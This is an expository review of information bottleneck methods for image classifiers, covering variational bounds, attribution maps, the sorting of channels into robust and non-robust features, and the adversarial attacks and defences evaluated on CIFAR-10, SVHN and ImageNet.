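The objective limits how much information Z carries, but not how easily an attacker can change Z. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, observe that rescaling the input leaves the solution unchanged. If an input has variance 1 and a unit adds noise of variance 1, 0.5 bits pass. If the same input is stored at a tenth of the scale and the unit multiplies it by ten before adding the noise, 0.5 bits still pass, but changing the input by 0.1 now moves the unit by 1 instead of 0.1.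 Pensia and colleagues therefore add a penalty on Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of Z changes with the input. The Fisher information is 1 for the first unit and 100 for the second.

Neither term of the bottleneck objective can be computed exactly for a deep network. Finding p(z) requires averaging p(z|x) over every image that could occur, and so does finding p(y|z), the true probability of each label given Z, with the same kind of average. Tishby and colleagues gave an algorithm for finite sets of inputs whose joint probabilities with the labels are known, and a solution also exists when all the variables are jointly Gaussian, but photographs don't meet either condition.

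### A bound that a network can compute

In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) replaced each unknown distribution with one that a network can calculate. They assumed that Z depends on the label only through the image.

For the label term, the definition of mutual information gives

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E [ log p(y|z) ],

where H(Y) is the entropy of the labels. Alemi and colleagues substitute q(y|z), the probability that the classifier assigns to the label, for the unknown p(y|z). The average of log p(y|z) − log q(y|z) is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative, and

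I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − E [ −log q(y|z) ].

The last term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With ten equally common classes, H(Y) is 2.30 nats, so an average loss of 0.30 nats means Z carries at least 2.00 nats of information about the label.

For the input term, they replace p(z) with a fixed reference distribution r(z), such as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. Adding and subtracting log r(z) inside the average gives

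E_x [ D( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ] = I(Z;X) + D( p(z) ‖ r(z) ).

The last divergence cannot be negative either, so the left side is at least as large as the mutual information. The two are equal only if the reference is the true p(z). This result is also a lemma in Tishby and colleagues' paper.

Putting the two bounds together and dropping H(Y), which training cannot change, gives the loss

E [ −log q(y|z) ] + β E_x [ D( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ].

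The second bound holds only if r(z) is the same for every image. The derivation averages p(z|x) over all images to get p(z), which works only if log r(z) doesn't depend on x. If r could depend on x, we could set it equal to p(z|x), and the KL divergence between them would be zero however much information passed. For the Gaussian channel with noise variance 1/15, the divergence would then be 0 even though the channel transmits 2 bits.

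The reference distribution can depend on the label, but the penalty then measures something different. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant called the conditional entropy bottleneck, which uses a separate Gaussian for each class as the reference. Its penalty is an upper limit on the information that Z carries about the image beyond what the label already provides.

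Alemi and colleagues' network computes a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension of Z. It then draws a random number ξ from a standard Gaussian and sets z to the mean plus the standard deviation times ξ. Gradients can pass through this calculation, so the network learns how much noise to add during training.

On MNIST, this method cut the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. The error rose steeply once β exceeded about 0.01, when too little information remained to distinguish ten digits. For ImageNet, the bottleneck was trained on the features of an existing network that was 80.4% accurate. At β = 0.01, Z carried about 45 bits per image and accuracy was 80.12%, compared with over 10,000 bits and 78.87% at β = 0. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits, so even the 45-bit version kept more information than the label. The paper also reported better resistance to attacks, though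 Korshunova and colleagues suspect that gradient masking inflated such results.

### Adding noise to a network that is already trained

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, used the same bound to find which regions of a picture a trained network needs for a prediction. Their method, information bottleneck attribution (IBA), keeps all the weights fixed and replaces the activations R of one middle layer with

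Z = λR + (1 − λ)ξ.

The noise ξ is Gaussian, with the same mean μ and standard deviation s as the unit's activation across many images. Each unit has its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 noise replaces it completely. Reducing the signal as the noise increases keeps the values closer to the range the later layers received in training.

The reference distribution for each unit is a Gaussian with the same mean μ and standard deviation s, whatever the image. The cost is then a divergence between two Gaussians, for which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, give the general formula. For an activation a standard deviations from its mean, it simplifies to

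cost = −log(1 − λ) + ½ [ (1 − λ)² + λ²a² − 1 ].

If an activation two standard deviations above its mean is mixed half and half with noise, the result is centred one standard deviation above the mean and has half the reference's standard deviation. The first term of its KL divergence from the reference is −log ½ = 0.69 nats and the second is ½(0.25 + 1 − 1) = 0.125 nats, for a total of 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. The table gives the divergence in bits for other mixtures.

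| λ | Activation at its mean | Activation two standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The KL divergence for one image is one term in an average, and that average is an upper limit on the mutual information. If a unit's activations are Gaussian and every image has λ = 0.5, the average is 0.64 bits. The signal and the noise then have equal variance, so the unit transmits 0.5 bits. The average is higher because the mixture of signal and noise has only half the variance of the reference distribution. Schulz and colleagues also sum the KL divergences of all units as if the units were independent, so they count shared information more than once.

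### Fitting the noise to one image

For each image, Schulz and colleagues choose the λ values that minimise

cross-entropy + β × total cost.

The search starts with every λ at about 0.993, so almost all the information passes through. It then takes ten gradient steps, each using ten copies of the image with different noise, and λ is blurred slightly to prevent a grid pattern. Adding up the information in all channels at each position gives a map in bits, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. In a photograph of monkeys in a tree, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and the tree almost none.

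The network doesn't need a region that lets no information through, because noise has replaced everything there and the prediction still holds. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network may still use that region when no noise is added.

The weight β determines how much noise the search adds. Because the number of units in a layer, k, is very large, β is expressed as a multiple of 1/k. When β is 1,000/k or more, the search discards all the information in the layer and the probability of the correct class falls to zero.

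The cross-entropy term requires a label, which affects how to interpret the results. Schulz and colleagues also built a readout bottleneck, in which a second network learns from the training set to predict λ. For a new image, this network predicts λ from the activations alone, without a label. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with each type of noise. Without noise, the accuracy was 76.0%.

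| β | Noise fitted to each image and its label | Noise predicted without the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01/k | 100% | 76.1% |
| 0.1/k | 96.3% | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 100% | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 42.7% | 30.2% |

At 10/k, the two versions let through similar amounts of information, averaging 0.098 and 0.079 per unit, but their accuracies differ by 32 points. Schulz and colleagues attribute the high accuracies to the fitted noise suppressing evidence against the target class. The noise can do this only because it is fitted using the target class. The procedure also violates Alemi and colleagues' assumption that the representation depends on the label only through the image. This is acceptable for a map of the evidence for a chosen class, but the accuracy after fitting is weak evidence of how well the original network classifies images.

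The problem also occurs in other explanation methods. *Don't be fooled* (2023) tested methods that use the true label to choose important features. A second model predicted the label better from the chosen features than from the full set, and the paper attributes most of this gain to label leakage. Some bottleneck methods avoid labels. For example, *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) uses the match between an image and a text as its target.

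### How well the maps identify what matters

Schulz and colleagues compared their maps with those of ten other methods on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and an older convolutional network, VGG-16. In one test, they used images in which people had drawn a box around the object. For a box of n pixels, they measured the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that fell inside it. In another test, they replaced square tiles of the image with a constant value, starting with either the most or the least important tiles. If the map is good, the network fails quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so the score is the area between the two performance curves.

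| Method | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 | Tiles, ResNet-50 | Tiles, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise fitted to each image, β = 10/k | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| Noise predicted by a second network | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| Best other method | 0.468 | 0.441 | 0.577 | 0.576 |
| Random map | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The tile scores are for tiles of 14 by 14 pixels. Fitted noise scored far higher than the other methods in the box test, but about the same as the best of them in the tile test. Schulz and colleagues chose their settings by maximising the tile score, while the other methods used their designers' settings, so the small lead on VGG-16 is weak evidence that fitted noise is better. The box test rewards maps that match where people see the object, even though a network may use something else, such as the railway tracks under a train.

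Zhang and colleagues tested IBA and other methods without relying on human judgement, by removing the highest-scoring pixels from CIFAR-10 images and retraining the network on what was left. Accuracy fell much sooner with IBA than with three of the other methods, where it didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone, so the pixels IBA selected did matter. IBA worked worse in early layers, where the Gaussian reference fits badly and the penalty overestimates the information. In a picture of a broom, the first layer's map showed the information spread almost evenly, with less of it on the broom.

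In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) made test images in which they knew what the network used. Starting from random noise, they optimised one small patch to raise the score of class A and another to raise the score of class B without affecting A, whether or not the first patch was present. An explanation of A should therefore ignore the second patch. IBA scored 0.211 (lower is better), behind two other methods (0.047 and 0.135) but well ahead of the remaining six (0.45 to 1.03). Moving the bottleneck from the last block of layers to the first worsened IBA's score to 0.315.

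The method did less well when two patches each sufficed to produce the same output. It tended to mark one as important and the other as unimportant, because discarding a duplicate reduces the information kept without affecting the prediction. Schulz and colleagues had warned of this for images that contain several copies of an object. The same should apply to channels. If two channels carry the same evidence, the search can fill one with noise even though the original network uses both.

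Other studies report related limits. On Covid-19 scans, *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2021) found that IBA outperformed Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based method, but marked too small an area. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (2025), Hong, Kim and colleagues object that a bottleneck in one layer misses evidence in the others, so they share one set of damping ratios across several layers. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applied IBA to text, but Zhang and colleagues found that it marked nearly every word as important on a recurrent text network.

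### Three uses of the same noise

Researchers use this noise to train classifiers, to explain individual predictions and to sort channels. The calculations are similar, but they differ in what they fit and how they use the label.

| Use | What the search adjusts | Where the label enters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a classifier | The weights, which also set the noise for each image | Training images only | A new classifier |
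| Explaining a prediction | One λ for every unit, for one image | The class to explain | A map of regions, in bits |
| Sorting channels | One noise scale σ for every channel, for one image | The true label of that image | Two groups of channels |

The purpose of the noise doesn't always determine when researchers add it. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) trains vision transformers with bottlenecks from the start to find out what information their attention layers pass between parts of an image.

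A classifier trained with a bottleneck never receives the labels of the test images, so its accuracy on those images is a fair measure. This doesn't hold for the other two rows of the table, where the search for the noise has already used the test labels.

In an attribution map, a unit that tolerates a lot of noise is considered unnecessary to the prediction, whereas in channel sorting, high tolerance counts as a sign of robustness. A channel may tolerate noise because its signal is strong enough to survive it or because later layers barely use the channel, and the amount of noise it tolerates is not enough to tell which.

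## Sorting the channels of a trained network by noise tolerance

In *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2021) sort the channels of one layer into two groups, which they identify with robust and non-robust features. They adapted the noise search that Schulz and colleagues used to find which regions of a picture a prediction needs. They keep the network's weights fixed and sort the channels separately for each image.

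They applied the method to two networks, VGG-16 and WideResNet-28-10, both adversarially trained using ten-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.03. The data sets were CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet.

### The algorithm

The inputs are an image x and its true label y. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Pass x through the network up to the last convolutional layer, and store the output Z, which has one map of numbers per channel.
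2. Compute the variance of the numbers in each channel's map. This is the channel's natural variance, v_k for channel k.
3. Give each channel an adjustable number s_k, starting at 0, and set its noise scale to σ_k = log(1 + e^(s_k)). This function, called softplus, keeps the noise scale positive. Each σ_k starts at log 2, or 0.69, so the noise variance σ_k² starts at 0.48.
4. Draw Gaussian noise ξ and compute Z + σξ, using each channel's own noise scale.
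5. Pass the noisy output through the rest of the network and compute the cross-entropy loss for the label y.
6. Add β times an information loss, which depends only on the noise scales and the natural variances.
7. Adjust every s_k to lower the total. Steps 4 to 7 run 200 times, using Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter.
8. Find the largest natural variance of any channel in the layer, and call it T. Channels with σ_k² above T are robust, and the rest are non-robust.
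9. Return to the original output Z, without noise. Set the non-robust channels to zero to get the robust features, or set the robust channels to zero to get the non-robust features.

The noise therefore serves only to sort the channels. The network later classifies the image from its original activations, with one group missing.

The search uses one noise scale for a whole channel, while that of Schulz and colleagues uses a separate ratio for every unit. It also differs from theirs in adding noise without reducing the signal.

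### The information loss and the threshold

The information loss is

½ Σ_k [ v_k/σ_k² + log(σ_k²/v_k) − 1 ].

This is the KL divergence between two Gaussians centred on the same activations, one with the natural variances and the other with the noise variances. Kim, Lee and Ro use it as the input term of the variational bound.

At the starting noise variance of 0.48, a channel with a natural variance of 0.04 has a first term of 0.083 and a logarithm of 2.486, so it contributes ½(0.083 + 2.486 − 1) = 0.785 nats. At a noise variance of 0.04, it contributes nothing. At 0.01, the first term is 4 and the logarithm is −1.386, so it contributes 0.807 nats. The information loss therefore pushes each channel's noise variance towards its natural variance, from above or below.

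The threshold for every channel is the largest natural variance in the layer. If that is 0.25, our channel counts as robust only if its noise variance ends above 0.25, more than six times its own natural variance. If its noise variance ends at 0.10, the channel counts as non-robust, even though 0.10 is still above its natural variance.

No channel's natural variance can exceed T, so the information loss alone would bring every channel's noise down to the threshold or below. After the search converges, a channel can remain above the threshold only if the cross-entropy term raises its noise.

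Kim, Lee and Ro reason that a channel can withstand an attack if the network still predicts the label when that channel carries a lot of noise. A small noise scale means the prediction depends on keeping the channel's values nearly unchanged, and they assume that a strong attack will change those values by more than the channel can tolerate. They connect this to the formal definition of a useful feature and treat the noise scale as a measure of a channel's correlation with the label.

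### Accuracy with one group of channels

For the main experiment, Kim, Lee and Ro sorted the channels using each unmodified test image and its true label. They then attacked the image, computed the last convolutional layer's output for the attacked version, and applied the same sorting to it. The rest of the network classified the image using all channels, only the robust ones, or only the non-robust ones.

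| Network and data | Clean: all | Clean: robust | Clean: non-robust | PGD: all | PGD: robust | PGD: non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 79.73% | 99.87% | 34.82% | 44.71% | 99.38% | 20.64% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 82.56% | 98.66% | 44.67% | 51.63% | 96.61% | 29.44% |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 90.35% | 99.76% | 57.09% | 48.92% | 97.91% | 32.18% |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 93.53% | 99.44% | 70.43% | 61.09% | 96.33% | 45.79% |
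| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 33.98% | 83.11% | 7.50% | 16.13% | 77.59% | 4.69% |
| WideResNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 43.13% | 96.35% | 6.07% | 18.84% | 90.37% | 2.83% |

The robust channels alone are much more accurate than the whole network, even on unmodified images. A PGD attack lowers VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 35 points when the network uses all its channels, by half a point with only the robust ones, and by 14 points with only the non-robust ones.

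They also used the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for a small change, measured by L2 distance, that makes the network misclassify an image. Under CW, the same network was 40.32% accurate with all channels, 99.85% with the robust ones and 13.66% with the non-robust ones. Kim, Lee and Ro conclude that attacks barely affect the robust channels, while accuracy with the non-robust ones falls as the attacks get stronger.

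They checked this with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that similar points are close together. The robust features of the ten CIFAR-10 classes formed separate clusters, both on unmodified images and on images attacked with PGD. The non-robust features of different classes were partly mixed on unmodified images and more mixed on attacked ones.

### Non-robust channels and the attacker's label

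In a second experiment, Kim, Lee and Ro tested whether the non-robust channels cause the wrong answer. They repeated the search on the attacked images and kept only those that the attack had caused the network to misclassify. They then measured how often the non-robust channels alone gave the same wrong label as the whole network.

| Network and data | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.78% | 93.43% | 93.72% |
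| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.35% | 95.06% | 94.42% |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 94.90% | 96.21% | 95.75% |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 96.13% | 96.44% | 97.65% |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 63.39% | 65.84% | 55.68% |
| WideResNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 60.82% | 63.64% | 56.84% |

For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the labels matched in about 93% of successful attacks. They matched less often on Tiny-ImageNet, but random guessing among its 200 classes would match only 0.5% of the time. Kim, Lee and Ro take the high rates as evidence that non-robust features are the main cause of adversarial examples.

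### Pictures of the two groups

Kim, Lee and Ro also used feature visualisation to show what each group of channels responds to. This method uses gradient steps to find an input image that strongly activates the chosen channels. It penalises fine-grained patterns and applies random transformations during the search, because otherwise the image usually looks like noise.

The network classified an unmodified photograph of a deer as "deer" when it used the whole layer or only the robust channels, but as "frog" when it used only the non-robust channels. After a PGD attack, it classified the photograph as "frog" with the whole layer and still as "deer" with only the robust channels. The pictures followed the same pattern. Those made from the non-robust channels, and those made from the whole layer after the attack, resembled the wrong class.

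They then blended the two groups in steps of a tenth, from only robust to only non-robust. The pictures changed smoothly from the true class to the attacker's class, for example from a deer to a bird.

Kim, Lee and Ro conclude from these results that both groups contain information people can recognise, so they disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about whether people can make sense of non-robust features. Kim, Lee and Ro also conclude that the pictures help explain why a particular attack produced a particular wrong label.

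### The bottleneck weight and standard models

As β rises, the number of robust channels falls steadily and the number of non-robust channels grows, as expected if the information loss lowers noise below the threshold.

As β increases, the accuracy of the robust channels first rises, then falls. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the non-robust channels become steadily more accurate, and for some networks they overtake the robust ones once β exceeds 5. Kim, Lee and Ro attribute the non-robust group's gain to robust channels that are misplaced in it when β is large.

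They chose β from these accuracy curves. It was 0.3 for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 0.5 for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, and 1.0 for the WideResNet on SVHN. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was 0.3 for both networks.

The method does not work on standard models. When Kim, Lee and Ro repeated the experiment on networks without adversarial training, the search classed far fewer channels as robust than as non-robust, and the non-robust channels were more accurate. Their explanation is that standard models also rely on non-robust features, so how well a channel predicts the label doesn't indicate whether it is robust. They therefore restricted the method to adversarially trained models.

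### An attack on the non-robust channels

Kim, Lee and Ro also used the sorting to design an attack. They approximate the network's output under noise as its output with noise in only the robust channels, plus a correction proportional to the noise scales of the non-robust channels. When those scales are small, the correction is close to zero and the prediction holds, so increasing the scales should make the prediction fail.

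An attacker cannot set the noise scales, because they are part of the search, not the network. The non-robust feature attack (NRF) of Kim, Lee and Ro instead adds the size of the loss gradient in the non-robust channels to the objective of the CW attack. It looks for a change to the image that makes the network misclassify it and makes the loss as sensitive as possible to those channels.

| Network and data | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | CW | NRF |
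|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 79.7% | 44.7% | 42.0% | 40.3% | 27.4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 82.6% | 51.6% | 49.8% | 45.5% | 17.1% |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 90.4% | 48.8% | 39.9% | 33.3% | 12.6% |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 93.5% | 61.1% | 55.5% | 40.7% | 13.4% |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 34.0% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 12.0% | 6.7% |
| WideResNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 43.1% | 18.8% | 18.1% | 13.5% | 5.3% |

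CW is the fairest comparison for NRF because the two share an L2 limit and the same settings, whereas PGD and AutoAttack have an L-infinity limit of 0.03. NRF reduced accuracy more than CW did in every row.

The NRF attack also lowered accuracy more than CW did on networks trained with two variants of adversarial training. TRADES penalises differences between a network's predictions on an image and on its attacked version, and MART puts more weight on images the network already gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, these networks were 42% to 47% accurate under CW and 20% to 31% under NRF.

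To check that the choice of channels mattered, Kim, Lee and Ro also tried the same attack with the robust channels, and reducing each group's gradient instead of increasing it. The table gives the accuracy of the two CIFAR-10 networks.

| What the attack does to the gradient | VGG-16 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Increases it in the non-robust channels | 27.4% | 17.1% |
| Increases it in the robust channels | 35.9% | 28.9% |
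| Reduces it in the non-robust channels | 67.5% | 74.8% |
| Reduces it in the robust channels | 74.6% | 79.5% |

Increasing the gradient in the non-robust channels was the most effective attack, which Kim, Lee and Ro attribute to the brittleness of those channels. On CIFAR-10, increasing it in the robust channels also lowered accuracy more than the CW attack did. On SVHN, the WideResNet was about equally vulnerable whichever channels were targeted, with accuracies of 13.4% and 15.6%.

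Kim, Lee and Ro conclude that they have completely separated robust from non-robust features inside a network, and that the non-robust features explain both why attacks succeed and which wrong label the network assigns. They suggest using the two groups of features to detect attacks and build defences.

### Training with the sorted channels

Lee and Ro (2023), in *Robust Proxy*, sort the channels the same way but use the result to protect images instead of attacking them. For each image, they look for a small perturbation that keeps the prediction correct and reduces the loss gradient in the non-robust channels. If those channels have less influence on the prediction, the image should be harder to attack.

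They first tested this on existing networks. They added a separate helpful perturbation to each test image, then attacked the result with 20-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of an ordinary adversarially trained network rose from 46.5% to 75.3%. They then learned one perturbation per class from the training images and added it to every test image of that class, which gave 69.2% accuracy. Both tests require knowing the true class of the test image, so neither is a usable defence.

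Lee and Ro propose a defence that needs no labels at test time. They take one training image of each class, add that class's perturbation, and store the network's features for the result as a "robust proxy". They then continue adversarial training with an extra loss that pulls each image's features towards the proxy of its own class and pushes them away from the others. They recompute the proxies every five passes through the data.

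With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 83.8% to 84.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.0% to 48.9%. Across four kinds of adversarial training and two architectures, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose by 1.5 to 2.8 points. These comparisons don't separate the effect of sorting the channels from the effect of drawing images of the same class together, which might help by itself.

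*FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the sorting to transfer robustness from a large "teacher" network to a small "student" when the original training images are unavailable. The student learns from synthetic images made by a generator. Li, Lu and colleagues noticed that the student resisted attacks much better on some classes than on others, and that attacks tended to push images towards a few vulnerable classes.

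To counter this, they sort the teacher's channels for each synthetic image, using the generator's intended class as the label. They pass only the non-robust channels to the rest of the teacher and train the generator to make the resulting prediction as close as possible to equal probabilities for all classes, which should prevent any class from being an especially easy target. Two other changes produce more images of the weaker classes and spread the attacks used in training over more target classes.

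With a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.3%, compared with 36.4% for the best earlier method. Accuracy on the weakest class was 19.6%, compared with 18.5%. With a smaller student, MobileNet-V2, accuracy on the weakest class improved from 13.7% to 20.1%.

Li, Lu and colleagues also removed one component at a time. Without the images made using the sorted channels, the ResNet-18's average accuracy under PGD fell from 55.1% to 54.0%, and its accuracy on the weakest class fell from 38.6% to 37.5%. Without the extra images of weaker classes, accuracy on the weakest class fell to 34.6%. The sorting therefore contributed about one point to each measure, and most of the gain in fairness came from other components.

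### Learning the separation during training

Other methods build the separation into the network, so that separating the features of a new image requires no search or label. *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) adds a module, FSR, that scores every position in every channel instead of whole channels. The module is designed to repair the non-robust part instead of discarding it.

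A small network predicts a mask m with values between 0 and 1 for the layer's output f. The robust part is m × f, and the non-robust part is (1 − m) × f. During training, an auxiliary classifier must predict the true label from the robust part and the most likely wrong label from the non-robust part, which teaches the small network to separate the two. A second small network then adjusts the non-robust part until the auxiliary classifier can predict the true label from it. The module adds the robust part and the adjusted non-robust part and passes the sum to the next layer.

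FSR raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 44.11% to 46.41%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 85.02% to 81.46%. Kim, Cho and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials* (2023) report a smaller gain on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under the strongest combination of FGSM, PGD and CW rose from 22.46% to 22.95% and clean accuracy fell by one point.

They also passed each part on alone, as Kim, Lee and Ro had done.

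| Features passed to the rest of the network | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Robust part | 45.82% |
| Non-robust part | 28.39% |
| Repaired non-robust part | 44.52% |
| Robust and repaired parts together | 46.41% |

The robust part does much better than the non-robust part, so the module separates activations by how well they withstand attacks. But without the test labels, the robust part alone falls far short of the 99% accuracy that Kim, Lee and Ro reported under PGD. The non-robust part also retains considerable information about the true class.

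Training the network without one of the two stages better measures how much separation contributes. Without the repair stage, accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.96%, less than a percentage point above the plain network. Without the separation stage, with the second small network adjusting all the features, accuracy was 45.47%. Repair alone helped more than separation alone, and using both gave the highest accuracy.

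Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, neither remove channels nor repair them. Their module, A3, divides the channels into two groups with a learned mask and multiplies each group by a factor between 0 and 1. If s_1 is the total size of the layer's activations and s_2 is the size of those inside the mask, the module computes

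r = ln(1 + s_2) / ln(1 + s_1).

The module weakens the channels by multiplying those inside the mask by 1 − r and the others by r. During training, it also makes an amplified copy, with factors of 1 + r and 2 − r respectively. An extra loss penalises the network whenever the weakened version of an attacked image gives a higher cross-entropy than the amplified copy. At test time, the module uses only the weakened version.

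Gonçalves and colleagues compared A3 with earlier modules, including CAS and CIFS (both 2021), which suppress channels estimated to be irrelevant to the correct answer. FTA2C (2026) refines FSR by bringing the features of an image and its attacked version closer together. The table shows the modules' CIFAR-10 results with ordinary adversarial training.

| Module | ResNet-18, 20-step PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
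|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.12% | 44.28% | 48.18% |
| CAS | 50.02% | 43.40% | 46.62% |
| CIFS | 51.30% | 43.65% | 46.59% |
| FSR | 51.45% | 45.92% | 48.80% |
| FTA2C | 52.03% | 45.42% | 48.10% |
| A3 | 58.66% | 47.28% | 51.62% |

CAS and CIFS appear to help under PGD, but under AutoAttack they lowered accuracy in all 18 combinations of data set, architecture and training method that Gonçalves and colleagues tried. FSR raised AutoAttack accuracy in 14 of the 18, and A3 raised it in all of them. Even for A3, the gain on ResNet-18 shrinks from 9.5 points under PGD to 3.0 under AutoAttack, so PGD results alone exaggerate these modules' benefit.

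Gonçalves and colleagues also tested the same trained ResNet-18 with A3 switched off, and it still had 46.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. About 2.4 points of the 3.0-point gain therefore came from training with the module, and only about 0.6 from rescaling channels at test time. Removing the channels inside the mask did not make the network more robust, as accuracy stayed almost the same at 46.55%. Removing the channels outside the mask cut accuracy to 15.13%, because the network had learned to depend almost entirely on them.

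### Divisions that do not follow channels

A channel may carry parts of several features, so some researchers divide the representation in other ways. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) uses the eigenvectors of the feature covariance, the directions in which a layer's features vary independently of one another. Each direction can combine many channels. The method scores the directions for robustness and uses only the highest-scoring ones to classify an image.

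The paper also includes pictures made from the two sets of directions. Those from the non-robust directions look noisy, but the paper suggests that these directions may still hold useful information, because clean accuracy drops without them. It warns against drawing conclusions from the pictures' appearance, since the differences come mainly from how much the features vary in each direction. Kim, Lee and Ro are less cautious about visualisations, although the two methods produce their pictures differently.

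*Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) trains a network to produce two sets of features. One loss makes the robust features of an image and its adversarial example similar, and another trains the non-robust features to capture what the attack changed. In a plot of frog images, the robust features of ordinary and attacked images occupy the same region, and the non-robust features lie apart. Because the losses train the network to produce this arrangement, the plot confirms that training worked but is not independent evidence that the data contain two kinds of feature.

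*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) applies a similar division to ordinary image corruptions instead of attacks. It scores pathways through a network by how robust they are and compares the top half with the bottom half. For each half, it trains a new linear classifier on clean images, which lets the final layer adapt to the missing pathways. Kim, Lee and Ro keep the original final layers, which were never trained with whole groups of channels set to zero. In *Suppress and Diversify*, the robust half did better across 15 types of corruption, and its loss changed less sharply around each point.

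## Classifiers trained with bottlenecks or injected noise, tested by strong attacks

Adding noise during training might change what a network learns, while adding it afterward can at best sort the features the network has already learned. Several groups have hoped that limiting how much information a network can carry would make it drop its non-robust features first. Their early results looked good, but most of them came from tests with weak attacks.

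### Why compression need not remove fragile features

The argument for bottlenecks is that an image contains far more detail than its label requires. That detail includes fragile patterns, which a network might discard if it is penalized for every bit of information it keeps. Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) report in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* that Ian Fischer attributed the vulnerability of neural networks to the excess information they keep about the training data.

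However, the bottleneck objective penalises the amount of information in Z, not its fragility. In the earlier example with 901 features, if Z can hold only one bit, that bit could be the sign of the first feature or the sign of the average of the 900 weak ones.

| Bit stored in Z | Information about the input | Information about the label | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the first feature | 1 bit | 0.71 bits | 95% |
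| Sign of the average | 1 bit | 0.99 bits | 0.13% |

The penalty is the same for both bits, so the fragile bit scores higher for every β. Compression favors dropping non-robust features only if they are less informative than the robust ones.

Korshunova and colleagues built a toy problem in which this condition holds. Each input has two numbers. The first lies between 0 and 10 if the label is +1 and between −10 and 0 if it is −1, so its sign always gives the label. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The second number's sign carries 0.53 bits of information about the label on its own, but adds none once the first number's sign is known. An ideal bottleneck would pass on the sign of the first number and discard everything else. The resulting classifier would also be fairly robust, because the first number is usually much further from zero than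 the second.

They trained a variational information bottleneck (VIB), the method of Alemi and colleagues, on this problem. The classifier still used the second number, so shifting that number by 1 against the label could fool it. They simulated this attack by testing on points from the sparse regions of the data, because a standard L-infinity attack could have changed the true label of some points. They suggested several possible causes, including the training algorithm, the approximations in the objective and the competition between its two terms, but did not establish which was responsible.

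Korshunova and colleagues also tried a version of the 901-feature problem with 100 weak features, each with mean 0.3y. The bottleneck improved robustness in this version, but only when the classifier averaged its predictions over several noise samples. They had expected compression to favour the first feature. But the average of the weak features is again correct 99.87% of the time, so it is still the better choice if only one bit can be kept. Compression alone therefore doesn't readily explain the gain.

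### Bottlenecks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The same study tested VIB and the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), the variant with a separate reference Gaussian for each class, on real images. In CEB, the network learns the mean μ_y of each class's Gaussian. Every Gaussian has variance 1 in each dimension, so the loss for an image x with label y reduces to

cross-entropy + e^(−ρ) · ½ ‖μ(x) − μ_y‖²,

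where μ(x) is the mean of Z for that image. A lower ρ means more compression. The penalty pulls all the training images of a class towards one point, but it doesn't limit how far a small change to an image can move μ(x).

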